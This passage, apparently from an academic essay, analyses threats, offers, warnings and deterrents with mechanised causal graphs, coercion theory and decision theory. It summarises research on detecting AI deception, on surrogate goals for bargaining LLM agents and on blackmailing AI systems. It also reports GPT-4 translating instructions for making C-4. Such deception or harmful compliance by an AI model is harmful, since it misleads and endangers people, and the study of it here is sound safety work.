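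The definition in Ward and colleagues inherits this problem. Suppose A gets 3 from B's payment and another 1 from B being the sort of party that pays. Fixing B's rule is now sufficient by itself, but fixing the payment is not. The definition therefore implies that A intends the rule but not the payment, which is hard to believe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this by adding a variable for whatever the agent values in the means, such as the student's sense of accomplishment. Here, that would be A's satisfaction at having a compliant B. The payment and the satisfaction then form a minimal set, so A intends both.

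### How much of the gain comes from the change in B's rule

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer. We can measure how much B's change of rule contributes by working out what the threat would be worth to A without it. A's payoffs for each combination of rules are:

| A's rule | B's rule held at "refuse" | B's rule held at "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | 0 | 3 |
| Punish if and only if refused | −1 | 3 |

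The threat raises A's payoff from 0 to 3, a total effect of 3. If A adopts the threat while B's rule stays at "refuse", A gets −1. The threat alone therefore lowers A's payoff by 1, so the change in B's rule must raise it by 4.

This calculation follows a method from statistics. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, dating from 2001) considers a treatment that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The treatment's natural direct effect is the effect it would have if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the treatment. In the demand example, A's threat corresponds to the treatment and B's rule to the aspirin. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this way of splitting an effect to 1992 work by Robins and Sander Greenland. In their terms, the threat has a pure direct effect of −1 and a total indirect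 effect of 4.

Everitt and colleagues' definition of an instrumental control incentive gives the same figure. If A keeps the threat but B follows the rule it would have had without one, A's payoff falls from 3 to −1, a difference of 4. Any threat to punish more than 60 per cent of refusals is also optimal for a leader, and the difference for these threats is between 3.6 and 4. Because the difference is never zero, A has an incentive to control B's rule.

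The size of the contribution depends on which rule we change first in moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right. If we change A's rule first, that change contributes −1 and the change in B's rule then contributes 4. If we change B's rule first, that change contributes 3 and the change in A's rule then contributes 0, because A never has to carry out the threat once B is certain to pay. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) makes the general point that such a decomposition is not unique when the cause and the intermediate variable interact. They interact here because A bears the cost of punishing only if A has the threatening rule and B refuses.

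Pearl gives each calculation a practical use. A firm considering hiding a decision from a competitor needs to know what the decision is worth if the competitor does not react. If the firm is considering a bluff instead, it needs to know what the competitor's reaction is worth without the decision. In the demand example, A gets −1 from a hidden commitment and 3 from a successful bluff.

To find A's reason for making the threat, it is better to hold B's rule at "refuse", because B would have gone on refusing if the threat had not changed its rule. A would then have lost 1 by making the threat, so the threat would not have been worth making without its effect on B's rule.

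The split can also show a difference that the definition of intention doesn't capture. Suppose A enjoys punishing people who refuse, so that punishing a refusal raises A's payoff by 1 instead of lowering it. The threat still gives A 3 when B pays, and A still counts as intending B's rule. But if B's rule stayed at "refuse", the threat would give A 1. The change in B's rule therefore contributes only 2 of the 3, and A would have had a reason to adopt the threatening rule even without that change.

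### A gift that triggers a fixed rule

Suppose B's rule is to return every gift with a better one, and A's giving doesn't change that rule. A gives B something worth 1 to A and gets back something worth 3, for a gain of 2. If we hold B's rule fixed, the gain is still 2, so none of it comes from a change in the rule.

The definition of intention gives the same result. If B's return gift were guaranteed, A would get 3 by giving nothing, so A intends B's act. Fixing B's rule changes nothing, because the rule would have been the same anyway. Giving nothing would still be worth 0, so A intends to use B's rule but not to change it.

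This contrast is only as reliable as the model, so one has to settle which model is right before applying the test. If B's rule already covers the punishing device, which lowers A's payoff by 0.5, A gains 2.5 with that rule held fixed, and the test doesn't distinguish the device from the gift. If B chooses a rule only after A has installed the device, holding B's rule at "refuse" gives A −1.5, and the change in the rule accounts for 4.

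The split is also hard to measure from events alone. Pearl notes that the direct effect generally cannot be estimated from standard experiments, because doing so would require observing the same individuals with and without the treatment. Once B has responded to the threat, we cannot observe what B would have done without it. If the game is repeated, an experimenter could let B settle into a rule, then impose the threat in a round where B cannot see it.

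### Inferring intention from behaviour

Because an observer often does not know an agent's payoffs or beliefs, Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. They represent the agent as a policy oracle, a function that returns the agent's policy for each intervention on its environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. The outcome must again belong to a minimal set.

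They prove that the behavioural and original definitions agree under two conditions:

- The agent maximises its expected utility under every intervention.
- It departs from the alternative policy only if doing so gives it strictly more utility.

The proof uses the fact that fixing outcomes at the values they have under π does not change how good π is. If the agent then switches to another policy, that policy must be at least as good as π in the new situation, which is what the original definition requires. Conversely, if fixing the outcomes makes another policy better than π, an optimal agent switches. The second condition is needed only when the two policies are equally good.

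The demand example has this tie. Once B is certain to pay, A gets 3 whether it threatens or never punishes. An A that keeps its old rule out of habit would then appear not to have intended B's payment, even if it made the threat only to get that payment. Any cost of maintaining the threat breaks the tie. If the device costs A 0.5, a guaranteed payment gives A 3 without the device and 2.5 with it, so an optimal A does not install it.

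Ward and colleagues illustrate the behavioural test with two kinds of AI system. The first plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In earlier experiments by other researchers, one agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put a coin in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect them, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They did not check every minimal set, which they say is infeasible in practice.

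The second system is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for medical help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get help.

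In another test, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept going if the user said "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to elicit "monkey" and then "banana", as one would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" was a means to getting them to say "banana".

The method can go wrong. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4, since its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the new wording may have led it to give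 more weight to avoiding harm.

In both explanations, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, and the same could happen in a test of A. Telling A that B will pay regardless might also suggest to A that somebody is watching, and A might drop the threat for that reason.

These were single exchanges chosen as illustrations, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. Two 2026 papers that cite Ward and colleagues continue this line of research. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* is about measuring what it calls functional intentionality in AI systems, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* is about agents built on language models.

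### From intention to deception

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023), a paper on deception, had already used a similar definition with several agents. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) summarises its definitions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour. T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently on observing that it was false.

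The example is a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. T sees what S does and wants to attack only a weak S. S gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. S's expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. If S were honest and retreated when weak, T would attack then, and S would get 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. But if T were never going to attack, S would get 3 by being honest. S therefore intends T not to attack, and when S is weak it deceives T about its strength.

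This extends the test to another agent's decision, but not to that agent's rule. T's best rule is "attack if and only if S retreats" whether or not S is honest. S still gains its 0.1 when that rule is held fixed, so the deception resembles the gift more than the threat. S changes what T sees and relies on T's existing response to it.

Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into an algorithm that checks whether a policy is deceptive, and tried it on this game and one other. During training, the algorithm rejected deceptive policies and kept the best honest one it found. They compared this with removing S's influence on T during training. Both methods prevented deception in both games. But in the second game, S could earn a payoff only by influencing T, so an agent trained without that influence learned nothing useful. The experiments held T's policy fixed, so T could not change its policy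 in response to S's, as it must for a threat to work.

### Where the test runs out

The restriction to one decision matters because threats often involve several decisions. A might send a letter, install a device and later decide whether to punish. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this to a single decision. The first is to combine all of an agent's choices into one policy, as the analysis of Π_A did, but then one can no longer tell which choice an incentive belongs to. The second is to hold the policy for every other decision fixed, but those policies often adapt.

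Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor's objective is to get high scores, and the critic's is to make its scores predict the actual reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world and get more reward, but under the single-decision criterion it has no incentive to do so. Their condition for using that criterion is that no other mechanism adapts to the intervention. In the demand example, B's rule does adapt, so it must appear in the graph as a variable.

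The result also depends on the alternatives in the reference set. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a philanthropist can support 5 schools and 4 clinics, support 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1, and running either programme costs 1. The philanthropist chooses the first programme. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, they intend to support both the schools and the clinics. If it also contains the second programme, they intend to support only the schools, because with 5 schools guaranteed they would switch to the programme with more clinics.

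A's threat is a similar case. If the only alternative were "always punish", fixing B's rule at "pay" would give A a payoff of 2, less than the 3 A gets from the threat. To reach 3, we would also have to fix A's act at "leave B alone", so A would count as intending that too. An observer who does not know which alternatives A considered may therefore get A's intentions wrong.

Finally, checking that a set is minimal can take a lot of computation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is among the hardest problems in a class thought to be harder than NP. Twenty possible outcomes form more than a million sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect real cases to be easier because usually only a few outcomes matter to an agent, and only 1,350 of those sets contain one to three outcomes. Ward and colleagues' version also requires minimal sets of settings.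 Ten chance events with two possible results each produce 1,024 settings, and the number of sets of those settings has more than 300 digits.

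## Telling threats from offers, warnings and deterrents

A can change B's decision rule on purpose without threatening B, as an employer does by promising wages. The papers on mechanised graphs do not define threats or offers. We can apply the graph and the intention test to four cases to see how far they can separate threats from offers.

### Four cases with the same graph

In every case B acts first, A sees what B did and responds, and both acts affect both payoffs.

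- The threat is the demand example, with A committed to punishing B if and only if B refuses to pay.
- In the offer, B can do A a service that is worth 5 to A and costs B 1. A can then give B a reward that costs A 2 and is worth 2 to B. A commits to giving the reward if and only if B performs the service.
- The warning is the variant of the demand example in which A gains 1 by punishing a refusal.
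- In the deterrent, B can steal something from A that is worth 3 to each of them. Reporting B costs A 1 and costs B 5. A commits to reporting B if and only if B steals.

The offer, like the threat, needs a commitment. Once B has performed the service, A gets 5 by keeping the reward and 3 by paying it. If A cannot commit to paying, B expects no reward and declines, and both get 0. If A visibly commits to paying, B gets 1 by performing the service and 0 by declining, so B performs it.

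| | Threat | Offer | Warning | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (A, B) if A cannot commit | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, −3) | (−3, 3) |
| Payoffs (A, B) if A visibly commits | (3, −3) | (3, 1) | (3, −3) | (0, 0) |
| What A's rule adds to A's payoff if B complies half the time regardless | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The mechanised graph has an edge from Π_A to Π_B in all four cases, because A's response always affects B's payoff. The intention test from Ward and colleagues also gives the same result in all four. If A chooses as a leader and B is guaranteed to have the rule of complying, A does at least as well by never punishing, rewarding or reporting, so A intends B to have that rule.

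### Warnings and the edge between the rules

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling distinguishes two kinds of threat. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked may only be describing what they would have every reason to do. Someone who threatens a costly strike over a few cents in wages is announcing something they would have no incentive to do. The warning case is an example of the first kind, and the demand case is an example of the second.

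We can tell threats from offers, warnings and deterrents by fixing B's decision rule and checking whether A keeps its own. Fixing B's rule cuts the edge from Π_A to Π_B without changing A's options or payoffs.

Suppose B complies half the time whatever A's rule is. In the demand example, A then gets 1 on average by punishing refusals and 1.5 by never punishing, so A drops the threat. With the warning's payoffs, A gets 2 on average by punishing refusals, which is more than it gets by never punishing, so A keeps the rule. The last row of the table shows how much A gains on average by keeping its rule in each of the four cases, and only the warning's value is positive.

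B's fixed rule must give each act some chance. If B were certain to decline the service, A would never have to deliver a promised reward and would have no reason to withdraw the promise. When every act is possible, A keeps its rule only if it would want to carry out its response once B had acted. A warning is therefore a conditional response that is credible without any commitment.

If A cares about its reputation, the modeller has to fix the rules of everyone A hopes to influence, not just B's. Suppose punishing B costs A 1 but convinces the next person to pay A 3. With only B's rule fixed, A would still punish B, and the test would wrongly class the demand as a warning.

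A threatener can also change its own incentives. Schelling's examples include staking one's reputation, signing a contract with a third party and handing the decision to an agent who is paid to carry out the threat. In the demand example, A could sign a contract to forfeit 2 if it lets a refusal go unpunished. After a refusal, A would then get −2 by leaving B alone and −1 by punishing, so it would punish even if B's rule were fixed. Any penalty above 1 has this effect. The test should therefore start with A's decision to sign. If B's rule were fixed, signing would not benefit A and would reduce its payoff by 1 whenever B refused, so A would not sign.

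A true warning can help both sides. If B wrongly believes that punishing would hurt A, B refuses and the payoffs are (1, −5). If A corrects this belief, B pays and the payoffs are (3, −3), so each gains 2. Schelling likewise observes that communicating one's incentives benefits both parties if it deters. The threat ends in the same payoffs, but it lowers B's payoff from 0 to −3, while the warning raises it from −5 to −3. The warning changes only what B knows about A's rule and payoffs.

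Threats and warnings may also differ morally. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson argues that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrong than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source, and wrong in a different way. He uses this against Mitchell Berman's view that threatening is wrong because the threatened act would be wrong.

### Offers and what the commitment costs A

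A drops both offers and threats when the edge is cut, so cutting it does not tell them apart. Schelling considers defining a promise by whether the other party welcomes it, or by whether the other party can enforce or waive it. Under the second definition, B could release A from giving a promised reward, whereas a threat that B could cancel would be useless. Schelling notes that this definition fails when someone achieves the effect of a promise through an irreversible act instead of a legal pledge.

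The first definition is also unreliable, because a threat may need a promise to work. In one of Schelling's games, relabelled here, B picks left or right and A responds with top or bottom. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B picks left | B picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **A responds with top** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **A responds with bottom** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Without commitments, A would answer left with top and right with bottom, so B picks left and A gets 2. Threatening to answer left with bottom does not help A, because B would still pick left, which gives B 1 rather than 0. Promising to answer right with top does not help either, because B would get 5 from left and only 4 from right. If A makes both the threat and the promise, B picks right and each gets 4. Given the threat, B benefits from the promise, but B would have been better off if A could not make promises.

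Schelling concludes that threats and promises are best seen as aspects of one tactic, conditional self-commitment, and that in simple cases we can distinguish them by the second party's interest. This fits the finding that the threat and the offer have the same graph.

David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) distinguishes threats by A's payoff instead of B's. It describes two pairs of farmers. In the first pair, one farmer's crops ripen early, and he assures his neighbour that he will return any help with the harvest. He is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by keeping his word. In the second pair, one farmer wants to stop helping to maintain a shared lane, and the other threatens to let it decay, which would hurt them both.

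Gauthier counts a conditional response as a threat only if carrying it out would leave both sides worse off. Refusing to help a neighbour who has not helped you is not a threat, because refusing does not leave you worse off. His condition excludes warnings for the same reason that cutting the edge does.

Gauthier judges whether an agent should carry out a commitment by comparing the result with what the agent would have had without making one. After B's service, paying the reward leaves A with 3. That is less than the 5 A would get by breaking its word, but more than the 0 it would have had without the commitment, so Gauthier considers it rational to pay. In the demand example, punishing a refusal leaves A with −1, which is worse than 0, so he considers it irrational. He also argues that a rational agent who knows this cannot sincerely make the threat.

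This comparison separates the offer from the threat without referring to B's payoff. It groups the deterrent with the threat, since reporting a theft leaves A with −4 instead of −3. Gauthier accepts that this argument undercuts his earlier defence of the rationality of deterrence.

Chance complicates the comparison. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange has an expected value of 6.4, so an assurance looks worthwhile. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him with 0 instead of 5, and under the rule he should break it. The neighbour can foresee this, so she expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping. She expects 9 from not helping, so she does not help.

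Threats, however, can become rational as part of a policy. Suppose A makes the demand of ten people, and eight pay while two refuse. Punishing the two leaves A with 24 − 2 = 22, which is far better than having no such policy. Gauthier rules out only threats so destructive that one failure would outweigh everything the policy could gain. MacIntosh (2022) says the 1994 theory counts only assurances as rational, which omits this allowance for policies. With the allowance, whether it is rational to carry out a commitment no longer distinguishes threats from offers.

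### Baselines for B

Most recent philosophers of coercion follow Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" and look instead at whether a proposal makes its recipient worse off. In Nozick's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing something if P aims to prevent it, P credibly tells Q of a consequence that would make doing it worse for Q than not doing it, and Q holds back partly for that reason. P's aim corresponds to an intention about Q's rule, and Q's reason to the response of Π_B to Π_A.

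An offer can meet these conditions, because B performs the service partly to avoid losing the reward. Nozick therefore compares the proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A robber's victim would normally keep both their money and their health, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent who asks for payment is making an offer, because a customer would not normally receive a free holiday.

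*Coercive Offers* (Stevens, 1988) discusses a version of this idea that Steiner proposed in 1975. Let a be the recipient's payoff from complying, b the payoff from not complying, and n the payoff if there had been no proposal:

- A threat has n > a > b. In the demand example, 0 > −3 > −5.
- An offer has a > b = n. In the service example, 1 > 0 = 0.
- A "throffer", which combines the two, has a > n > b. If A rewarded the service and also punished B for declining it, B might face 1 > 0 > −5.

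Checking that B ends up above the baseline is not enough to tell a throffer from a plain offer. B gets 1 in both cases, but under the throffer B would have been punished for declining.

Stevens objects that an offer can be bad. If A's reward were worth only 0.5 to B, performing the service would leave B at −0.5, and B would do better to decline. A would still be making an offer, but a would be less than b.

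Comparing B's payoff with a baseline can misclassify a warning as an offer. If B does not know that A gains by punishing, B would have refused without the warning and ended at −5. The ordering is then −3 > −5 = −5, which is Steiner's ordering for an offer. One therefore has to cut the edge to set warnings aside before making the comparison.

### Choosing the baseline

One possible baseline is B's payoff in the game when A cannot commit. An example from Nozick shows why this may be the wrong one. An owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to spare him if he performs some task. Suppose the beating costs the slave 5 and the task costs him 3. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens (n = −5), but a threat if the baseline is what the slave is morally owed (n = 0).

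The owner's incentives do not determine how to classify the proposal either. An owner who enjoys the beatings would have to commit to sparing the slave, just as A has to commit to paying the reward. Gauthier's comparison would then classify the owner's proposal as an assurance, which is hard to accept.

Nozick suggests that when the usual and moral baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, so the proposal is a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* contrasts this with Nozick's case of a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morally, the supplier should presumably provide no drugs at all, but the addict would prefer the usual arrangement, so Nozick uses the usual baseline and counts this proposal as a threat too.

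Michael Gorr asks why the recipient's preference should matter only when the two baselines differ. But if it always mattered, ordinary business would count as coercion. Customers would prefer free electricity, so a company that cut off people for not paying would be threatening them.

The usual course of events is also an unstable baseline for telling threats from offers. An ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a worse offer.

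David Zimmerman proposes comparing an offer with what the recipient would have had without the proposer's interference. Suppose an employer stops people on an island from building boats, then offers them work for a pittance. The work is better than destitution but worse than what they could have had on the mainland, so Zimmerman calls the offer coercive. A modeller could calculate this baseline by putting the employer's obstruction in the graph and then removing it. One reply is that any coercion lies in stopping the boats, and the job offer exploits the result.

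### Why the deterrent looks like the threat

The deterrent is a harder case because it is mathematically the same game as the threat. Take the demand example, subtract 3 from each of A's payoffs and add 3 to each of B's:

| B's act and A's response | Demand example | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| B complies, A does nothing | (3, −3) | (0, 0) |
| B complies, A punishes or reports | (2, −8) | (−1, −5) |
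| B does not comply, A does nothing | (0, 0) | (−3, 3) |
| B does not comply, A punishes or reports | (−1, −5) | (−4, −2) |

Adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs does not change which of its options is better, or by how much. The best responses, the mechanism edges and the results of the intention test are therefore the same in both games. No test that uses only these can distinguish between extorting 3 and protecting 3 against theft.

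A's commitment lowers B's payoff by 3 in both games, so comparing that payoff with what B gets when A cannot commit does not distinguish the demand from the deterrent. The games differ in who was entitled to the 3. If B is entitled to keep its money but not to steal A's, the demand makes B worse off than B ought to be and the deterrent does not. The baseline that separates them has to come from a view about property or morality, which the graph does not contain.

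Alan Wertheimer's account of coercion uses this kind of baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually because the proposer would violate their rights. A threat coerces the recipient if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. Reporting a thief violates nobody's rights, so the deterrent is not a threat in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accounts of this kind have trouble with justified coercion. Most people think the state coerces would-be thieves when it threatens them with prison, and that it is right to do so.

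Grant Lamond avoids this difficulty by looking at the coercer's intention. In his account, coercion puts pressure on someone through an intention to set back their interests. A does this to both the thief and the victim of extortion, so both cases count as coercion. Whether A is justified is a separate question, and answering it still requires a view about who was entitled to what.

### A definition for AI agents

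In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe threats in terms of the threatener's reasons. The threatener tries to get an asset from an AI agent by saying that, unless the agent hands it over, they will do something that harms the agent's owner and that they would "otherwise not be interested in".

A surrogate goal is meant to make such threats less harmful. Suppose Alice could threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob instructs his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat. In the demand example, the payoffs after a refusal and a punishment would change from (−1, −5) to (−1, 0), where the second number is now the payoff to B's owner.

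Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test ways of giving language models such a goal. Fine-tuning worked about as well as a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one and responds to the translation without seeing the original. Both were much better than a simple prompt at making the model respond to surrogate and ordinary threats in the same way. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, now an old model.

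Their description of a threat excludes warnings by requiring that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in the act, and it excludes offers by requiring that the act be harmful. It also excludes the deterrent, but only because it presents the asset as the agent's own, and a thief who leaves A's property alone is not giving up an asset of his own.

Without that assumption about ownership, a definition based on the threatener's reasons is too broad. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Suppose the second player commits to rejecting any share below 4. By turning down a share of 2, the second player would lose 2 and make the proposer lose 8, and the only reason to do so would be to influence the proposal. Whether this is extortion or a defence against an unfair division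 depends on how much of the 10 each player was entitled to.

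## Influence through prediction when the agents never communicate

In the threats so far, B learned A's rule from something A did. An agent can also respond to a rule it has only predicted. A might study how B makes decisions and send a demand because it concludes that B would pay. B's rule then affects what A does before B has done anything.

### Predicting a rule

Philosophers study this kind of dependence through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right in 99 per cent of earlier cases has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

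The decision D and the prediction P nearly always match, but neither causes the other. The prediction comes first, and the agent doesn't know what it was. An ordinary causal graph can explain the match only by adding a common cause, such as the agent's predisposition to take one box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use the mechanism nodes instead. They draw an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, which gives the path

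Π_D → Θ_P → P → U

The prediction changes if the agent's decision rule changes, but not if someone forces the agent to take a particular action at decision time. Kenton and colleagues' definition permits an arrow representing this dependence on the rule, and so does Hammond and colleagues' if the predictor is itself an agent.

In a second version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. This can make the problem contradictory. Suppose the agent's rule is to take one box if and only if the million is missing. If the predictor expects it to take one box and so puts the million in, the agent takes both. If the predictor expects it to take both and leaves the million out, the agent takes one. Neither prediction can be right. A graph in which the decision and the prediction depend on each other also contains a cycle.

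Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by banning such rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor ask what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The answer is one entry in the agent's decision rule, so it exists whatever the agent ends up seeing. They conclude that modellers should always draw an accurate prediction as depending on the decision rule rather than on the decision.

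The same trouble can arise with a threat. Suppose B gives money freely but never under pressure, and A threatens B if and only if it predicts that B will pay. If A predicts payment, it threatens B, who refuses. If A predicts refusal, it leaves B alone, and B pays. A avoids the contradiction if it instead predicts whether B would pay when threatened. B would not, so A makes no threat.

### What each decision theory varies

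Decision theories disagree about what an agent should imagine changing when it compares its options. MacDermott and colleagues express the three main ones as operations on a mechanised graph, where O stands for what the agent has observed:

- Causal decision theory intervenes on the act and maximises E[U | do(D = d), O = o].
- Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, treating it as evidence, and maximises E[U | D = d, O = o].
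- Functional decision theory intervenes on the rule, ignores the observation, and maximises E[U | do(Π_D = π)]. Its graph may also include arrows for logical dependence, which physical causation does not explain.

In the original problem, do(D = d) cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act carries no information about the prediction. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the opaque box contains. Conditioning on the act leaves the arrow in place, so taking one box is evidence of a rule that the predictor has probably recognised. On average, taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Functional decision theory gives the same two figures by changing the rule, which in turn changes the prediction.

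When both boxes are transparent, evidential decision theory switches to taking both, because the agent already knows what they contain. Functional decision theory still takes only one, even when the agent can see the million. This comes from updatelessness, which means choosing the rule without conditioning on what one has observed. An agent that chose a whole rule, but only after taking into account that the box is full, would take both boxes.

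An updateless agent does what it would have committed to in advance. If a causal or evidential agent could bind itself beforehand to leave the $1,000 whenever it saw the million, its expected winnings would rise from $11,000 to $990,010. An updateless agent gets the same benefit without binding itself. Causal, evidential and functional agents can each be updateless or not, so there are six possible theories.

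### A threatener that predicts

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies these ideas to blackmail. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy AI system $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher can predict the system's behaviour and releases the virus only if the system will pay. Paying is cheaper than refusing once the virus is out, but a system that would refuse never faces the virus.

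We can give the demand example the same structure. Suppose A threatens B only if it predicts that B would pay, and always carries out the threat if B refuses. If A makes no threat, neither side gains or loses. Let r be the probability that A predicts correctly, whichever rule B has.

- If B's rule is to pay, A threatens B with probability r, and B loses 3r on average.
- If B's rule is to refuse, A threatens B only by mistake, with probability 1 − r, and B loses 5(1 − r) on average.

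At r = 0.9 the losses are 2.7 and 0.5, so refusing is the better rule. The two are equal when 3r = 5(1 − r), which gives r = 0.625. Yet a B that has just received a threat loses 3 by paying and 5 by refusing, however accurate A is. What a theory recommends therefore depends on whether it takes the threat into account before choosing. The first two columns below come from MacDermott and colleagues, and the third applies their formulas to the threat, assuming that A's prediction responds to B's rule:

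| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | B has received a threat, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Pay |
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Pay |
| Functional, but updating on observations | One box | Two boxes | Pay |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Refuse |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Refuse |
| Functional | One box | One box | Refuse |

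More generally, if the demand is d and the harm is h, refusing is the better rule when r is above h/(d + h). A small demand backed by a severe punishment therefore requires a very accurate predictor before refusing is worthwhile. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise publish something that costs each side $1 million. They assume that the blackmailer always threatens those who would pay, so a payer loses $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09 per cent of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average, and a functional agent refuses. It pays once the error rate exceeds 0.1 per cent. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which it pays, presumably a slip for 0.11.)

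B's rule now influences A's behaviour. If the graph includes A's prediction as a variable, an arrow runs from Π_B to the mechanism of that prediction. If it doesn't, the arrow runs directly from Π_B to Π_A, because whether A threatens depends on what B would do. In the original demand example, subgame-perfect play gave an arrow only from Π_A to Π_B.

Prediction also makes threats profitable where they would otherwise fail. If A threatens everyone, it gains 3 from each payer and loses 1 on each refuser, so it needs more than 25 per cent of its targets to pay. If it threatens only those it predicts will pay, and is right 90 per cent of the time, it profits as long as more than about 3.6 per cent of the population would pay. A single B that refuses is then fairly safe, but a few payers are enough to keep threats profitable, and A will sometimes threaten a refuser by mistake.

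*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, a 2020 paper, calls the advantage of the functional agent "costless commitment". The agent treats its own way of deciding as if it were a public promise, which works better the more accurate the predictor is. Whether that makes refusing blackmail rational is disputed. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, criticising the functional theory, points out that blackmail is a standard example of a situation in which being irrational would be an advantage. A post called *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that the functional theory answers a different question from its supposed rivals and should be called a theory of commitment. On that reading there is less to disagree about, because refusing is the better rule to have even though paying is the better act once the threat has arrived. The graph represents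 the two questions as interventions on different nodes.

### Why accuracy is not enough

The figures above assume that A's prediction would change if B's rule did. A predictor can be accurate even if this is false. Suppose A predicts from age alone, having noticed that older shopkeepers usually pay and younger ones usually refuse, and is right 90 per cent of the time. If an older shopkeeper resolves to refuse, A will still threaten them.

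Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, models Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, and asks what would happen if a policy-maker imposed one theory on a whole population. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from evidential to causal decision theory raises the chance that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. Causal decision theory does better if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one. With the usual prizes this ratio is 0.001, so even a weak effect on the prediction favours taking one box. If the decision theory has no effect on the prediction, taking both boxes is better, however accurate the predictor has been.

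In the demand example, if B is threatened, it loses 5 by refusing and 3 by paying. A rule of refusing is therefore better for B only if adopting it would cut the chance of a threat by more than 40 per cent. With the shopkeepers, adopting it would not cut the chance at all, so B should pay.

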